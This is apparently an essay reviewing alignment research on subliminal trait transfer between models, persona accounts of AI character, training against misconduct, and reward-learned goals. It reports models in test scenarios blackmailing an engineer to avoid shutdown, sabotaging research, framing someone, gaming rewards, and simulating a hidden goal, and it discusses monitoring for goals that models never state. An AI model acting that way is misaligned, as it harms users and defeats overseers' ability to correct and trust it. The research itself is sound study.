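Student models trained on number sequences from a teacher that prefers a certain animal often name that animal more than before. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) quotes one student that answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a smaller open-weight model. The effect disappears if researchers shuffle the numbers within each response, as *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes, so it can't depend only on how often each number appears.

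Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on a shared starting point. A simplified version takes a teacher that acquired its trait through a small change Δ to its parameters. Let J be a table of how much each output on the number task shifts when each parameter shifts. At the start, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by

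student's change = η JᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step. The product of this change with the teacher's own change, Δ, is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. Learning to match the numbers therefore can't move the student away from the teacher overall, and usually moves it closer. If raising one parameter makes a model likelier both to write 7 after 3 and to name cats, a student can learn the number pattern by raising that parameter, and its answers about animals will change too. In a network with different starting parameters, the one that controls the number pattern may have nothing to do with cats.

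Cloud and colleagues failed to transfer traits between models that had started out separately. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) later found that teacher and student don't need to share starting parameters, training text, size or architecture for traits to transfer. It also found the effect without low-rank adapters (LoRA), the small add-ons that Centaur's developers used, which contradicts the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Still, researchers see the effect most consistently when both models have a common origin, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026).

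A network trained to imitate people has no common origin with them, and its parameters don't correspond to anything in a brain. The calculation above therefore gives no reason to expect that matching people's words would also move it toward parts of human motivation that the words don't reveal. The network has to learn human values from patterns in the text. This limitation is less worrying because people write constantly about what they want and why.

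The newer finding weakens this conclusion. If quite different networks can pass on a preference, learning from similar material may give them similar enough internal structure, and perhaps people share some of that structure too. But the teachers in these experiments were language models. In one of the two set-ups in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, the student also learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which recordings of people don't include. Nobody in this literature seems to have tested the idea directly by training a network on number sequences written by cat lovers or dog lovers and then asking it about animals.

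It's also unclear what the students acquire. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) observes that the teachers usually like the thing being tested, so the experiments don't show whether a student has picked up the liking or only the concept. A teacher that hated owls might also produce students that mention owls more often. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that students often move toward related traits as well as the teacher's own, as if the numbers carried an imprecise version of the trait.

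### Teaching the reasons for good behavior

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers looked for training that would improve behavior in situations unlike the training examples. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI with access to a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, and the AI can blackmail the engineer. The researchers averaged the rate of misconduct over this scenario and two others, which involved sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

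| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 22% |
| similar dilemmas, with the AI behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million | 3% |
| a larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Every example in the second row showed an AI declining to misbehave in a situation much like the test, yet the improvement was small. The examples in the last row were far less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice.

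The difference was clearer in a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misconduct in the audit, where the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, was trained on such dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, so its low blackmail rate had made it look safer than it was.

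Kutasov and colleagues conclude that models learn more from the reasons for good behavior than from demonstrations alone. The wording of the responses also mattered. Claude rewrote each response in the advice data to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%.

To get the responses with more ethical reasoning, the researchers instructed a model to have traits such as deep opposition to deception, recorded its responses, and removed the instructions before training. If that model came from the same family as the one trained on its responses, this setup is close to a subliminal learning experiment. Some of the improvement might then have come from statistical traces of the instructed character instead of the reasons given in the responses. Having an unrelated model paraphrase the responses would keep the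 reasons and probably remove the traces.

Training on documents also reduced blackmail. The researchers trained a base model on texts about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving admirably, none written to address blackmail, and then on ordinary chat. With a large, well-made set of documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that such documents can change how models generalize from later examples. They trained models on documents about different specifications of good behavior, then gave them identical fine-tuning, and the models generalized to different values. The fine-tuning examples were consistent with more than one set of values, as the red and green snacks were consistent with more than one taste, and the earlier documents determined which values the models learned.

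Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse only in settings close to those documents, and that the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. Training on documents about aligned AIs gave much the same scores on more realistic tests. Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Anthropic had published *Teaching Claude Why* seven months earlier, so the successes reported there probably depended on carefully made data and shouldn't be taken as typical of alignment training.

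### A character learned from text

Marks and colleagues explain many of these results with the persona selection model. To predict a story or an argument on a web forum, a network has to model the people in it, so pre-training teaches it to simulate many characters, or personas. These include real people, fictional people and the AIs of science fiction. Post-training then selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it. On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

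A made-up calculation shows how a few examples could have a broad effect. Suppose the network initially gives 99% weight to a conscientious Assistant and 1% to a malicious one. The conscientious character leaves a security hole in 1% of its programs and the malicious one in 50%. By Bayes' rule, one insecure program raises the weight on the malicious character to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user had asked for insecure code for a course, both characters would be about equally likely to provide it, so the weights would hardly change. This matches the result of Betley and colleagues' control. Marks and colleagues think real fine-tuning departs somewhat from Bayes' rule.

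The account also helps explain the bird-name result, since someone who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century. It also helps explain why stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues found that misconduct in one scenario rose when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had shaped a particular character.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested the idea more directly by training models on stories with pairs of characters who behaved in opposite ways. The assistant later behaved like whichever character was more assistant-like. This held even when the first question contained the trigger for the behavior, an instruction forbidding something. It also held for characters set up in base models with a few examples, where post-training can't have been responsible.

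*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) offers a rival explanation that doesn't involve characters. It argues that researchers should explain emergent misalignment by how similar the model's internal representations of the training data and the test questions are, and should avoid anthropomorphizing the model. Zhang and colleagues' finding that earlier activity predicts later misalignment is as consistent with this view as with the persona account. So is the result of *Story Imprinting*, because text about an assistant-like character presumably produces activity more like an assistant's.

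*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) leaves the same ambiguity. Its experiments first trained a model to respond to web text the same way under a special instruction, such as to act as a "Competitor", as it would by default. They then taught it a bad habit under that instruction and measured how well the habit stayed confined to it. For a habit of gaming the reward, this measure fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. Bringing the two characters closer let the habit spread, which might also explain why efforts to shape Claude's character often have only local effects. But it presumably also made the model's activity in the two settings more alike.

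One could try to separate the explanations by changing only what the training examples imply about their author, while keeping the examples and test questions fixed. For instance, one could first train a model on many documents stating that kind, expert teachers routinely leave security holes in code as exercises. If the persona account is right, the same insecure code should then corrupt the model much less. If general similarity is enough, the documents should matter only by changing how the model represents the code or the questions. Li and colleagues' method would make this experiment fairly easy to run.

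### Something behind the character

Even a perfect account of the Assistant would leave open what produces it. Marks and colleagues contrast two extremes. In the "operating system" view, the network simulates the Assistant and has no aims of its own. In the "masked shoggoth" view, the network has alien goals and plays the Assistant to further them. Under both views, the network acts as a helpful assistant in ordinary use, but under the second it might stop doing so in extreme situations.

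Some evidence counts against a strong shoggoth. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem without using the usual chat format, it continued the text as part of a programming file, much as a base model would. It showed no sign of aims that persisted outside the chat. But they also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message about a coin flip that would decide between a harmless mathematics problem and a program for poisoning a city's water. Sonnet wrote that the coin had landed on the harmless side 88% of the time and the harmful side 1% of the time, while the base model typically gave the two sides about equal probability.

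The Assistant wasn't supposed to be speaking at that point, so its preferences had affected text outside its own lines. Something could have been pursuing an outcome, or post-training might only have made words that lead toward poison less likely. A version of outcome devaluation would help distinguish these explanations. If the message said that the user would give the mathematics problem whichever way the coin landed, a system that chose words for their results would no longer have a reason to favor one side.

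The persona account is hard to falsify. Language models make some very unhuman mistakes, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these to the network simulating a humanlike character badly, as an author might accidentally give a character a wrong fact. That is reasonable for arithmetic, but if every unhuman behavior counts as poor simulation, the account explains as little as the flexible theories that Roberts and Pashler criticized. The account would be harder to defend if models skillfully pursued, across many settings, outcomes that no character in their training text would plausibly seek.

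Existing evidence that language models have unhuman goals is weaker than that. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that language models chose what to practice differently from people, and that telling them to act like human participants made little difference. This is evidence against using these models as stand-ins for people. It is less of a problem for the persona account, which predicts the behavior of an AI character rather than an average person.

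The account doesn't rule out alien goals, either. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model supplied the goal of making paperclips, a stock example from discussions of AI takeover. The people who wrote about such machines didn't want a world full of paperclips, so a network can learn from human text to simulate a goal that none of the writers held. The opening words strongly suggested a villain, so this example shows only that the model could produce one. The simulated goal would become an alien goal if the system acted on it and adapted when someone blocked its efforts.

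### What training on rewards changes

A system can also acquire goals without imitating any character. Networks have learned to play superhuman chess from rewards alone, without human games, and the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right without any training on text. An odd goal in a commercial assistant might therefore come from imitation, rewards, or both.

Marks and colleagues describe how rewards could add a goal to a language model while every reply still sounded like a person. If developers rewarded the model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to play one character and switch to another when the user started losing interest. The mechanism that chose between characters would then be aimed at keeping the user's attention, even if none of the characters wanted it. They expect that such a mechanism would be simple and might not work in situations unlike its training.

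Marks and colleagues also give reasons to expect post-training to reuse characters. Simulated people already have goals and ways of reaching them, and adapting these is probably easier than building new ones. But the more developers train a model on rewards, the more opportunity it has to learn something new. Marks and colleagues had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when this kind of training expanded greatly. That is an informal impression, and they think the account could still become much less useful.

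Kutasov and colleagues blame the blackmail mainly on a gap in safety training. Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of chat without tools, and they think the model fell back on what it had learned about fictional AIs in pre-training. As evidence against blaming rewards, they report that alignment improved during reinforcement learning and that the benefits of the earlier documents survived it. But these runs used tasks designed to encourage harmlessness, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of rewarding coding or other skills. And in OpenAI's experiment, the effects of documents tended to fade after training for reasoning.

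Binz and colleagues found that post-training makes language models worse at predicting people. A model should get worse at this if it has specialized in one helpful character, but also if it has developed an unhuman way of choosing, so the finding doesn't distinguish between the two. Experiments on base models, like those in *Story Imprinting*, are easier to interpret because rewards haven't yet influenced the models, but they can't show which goals rewards would add.

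Finding those goals may also take more than reading what a model writes. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so Anthropic's interpretability team is putting more work into monitoring internal activity, including for misaligned goals that a model never states.
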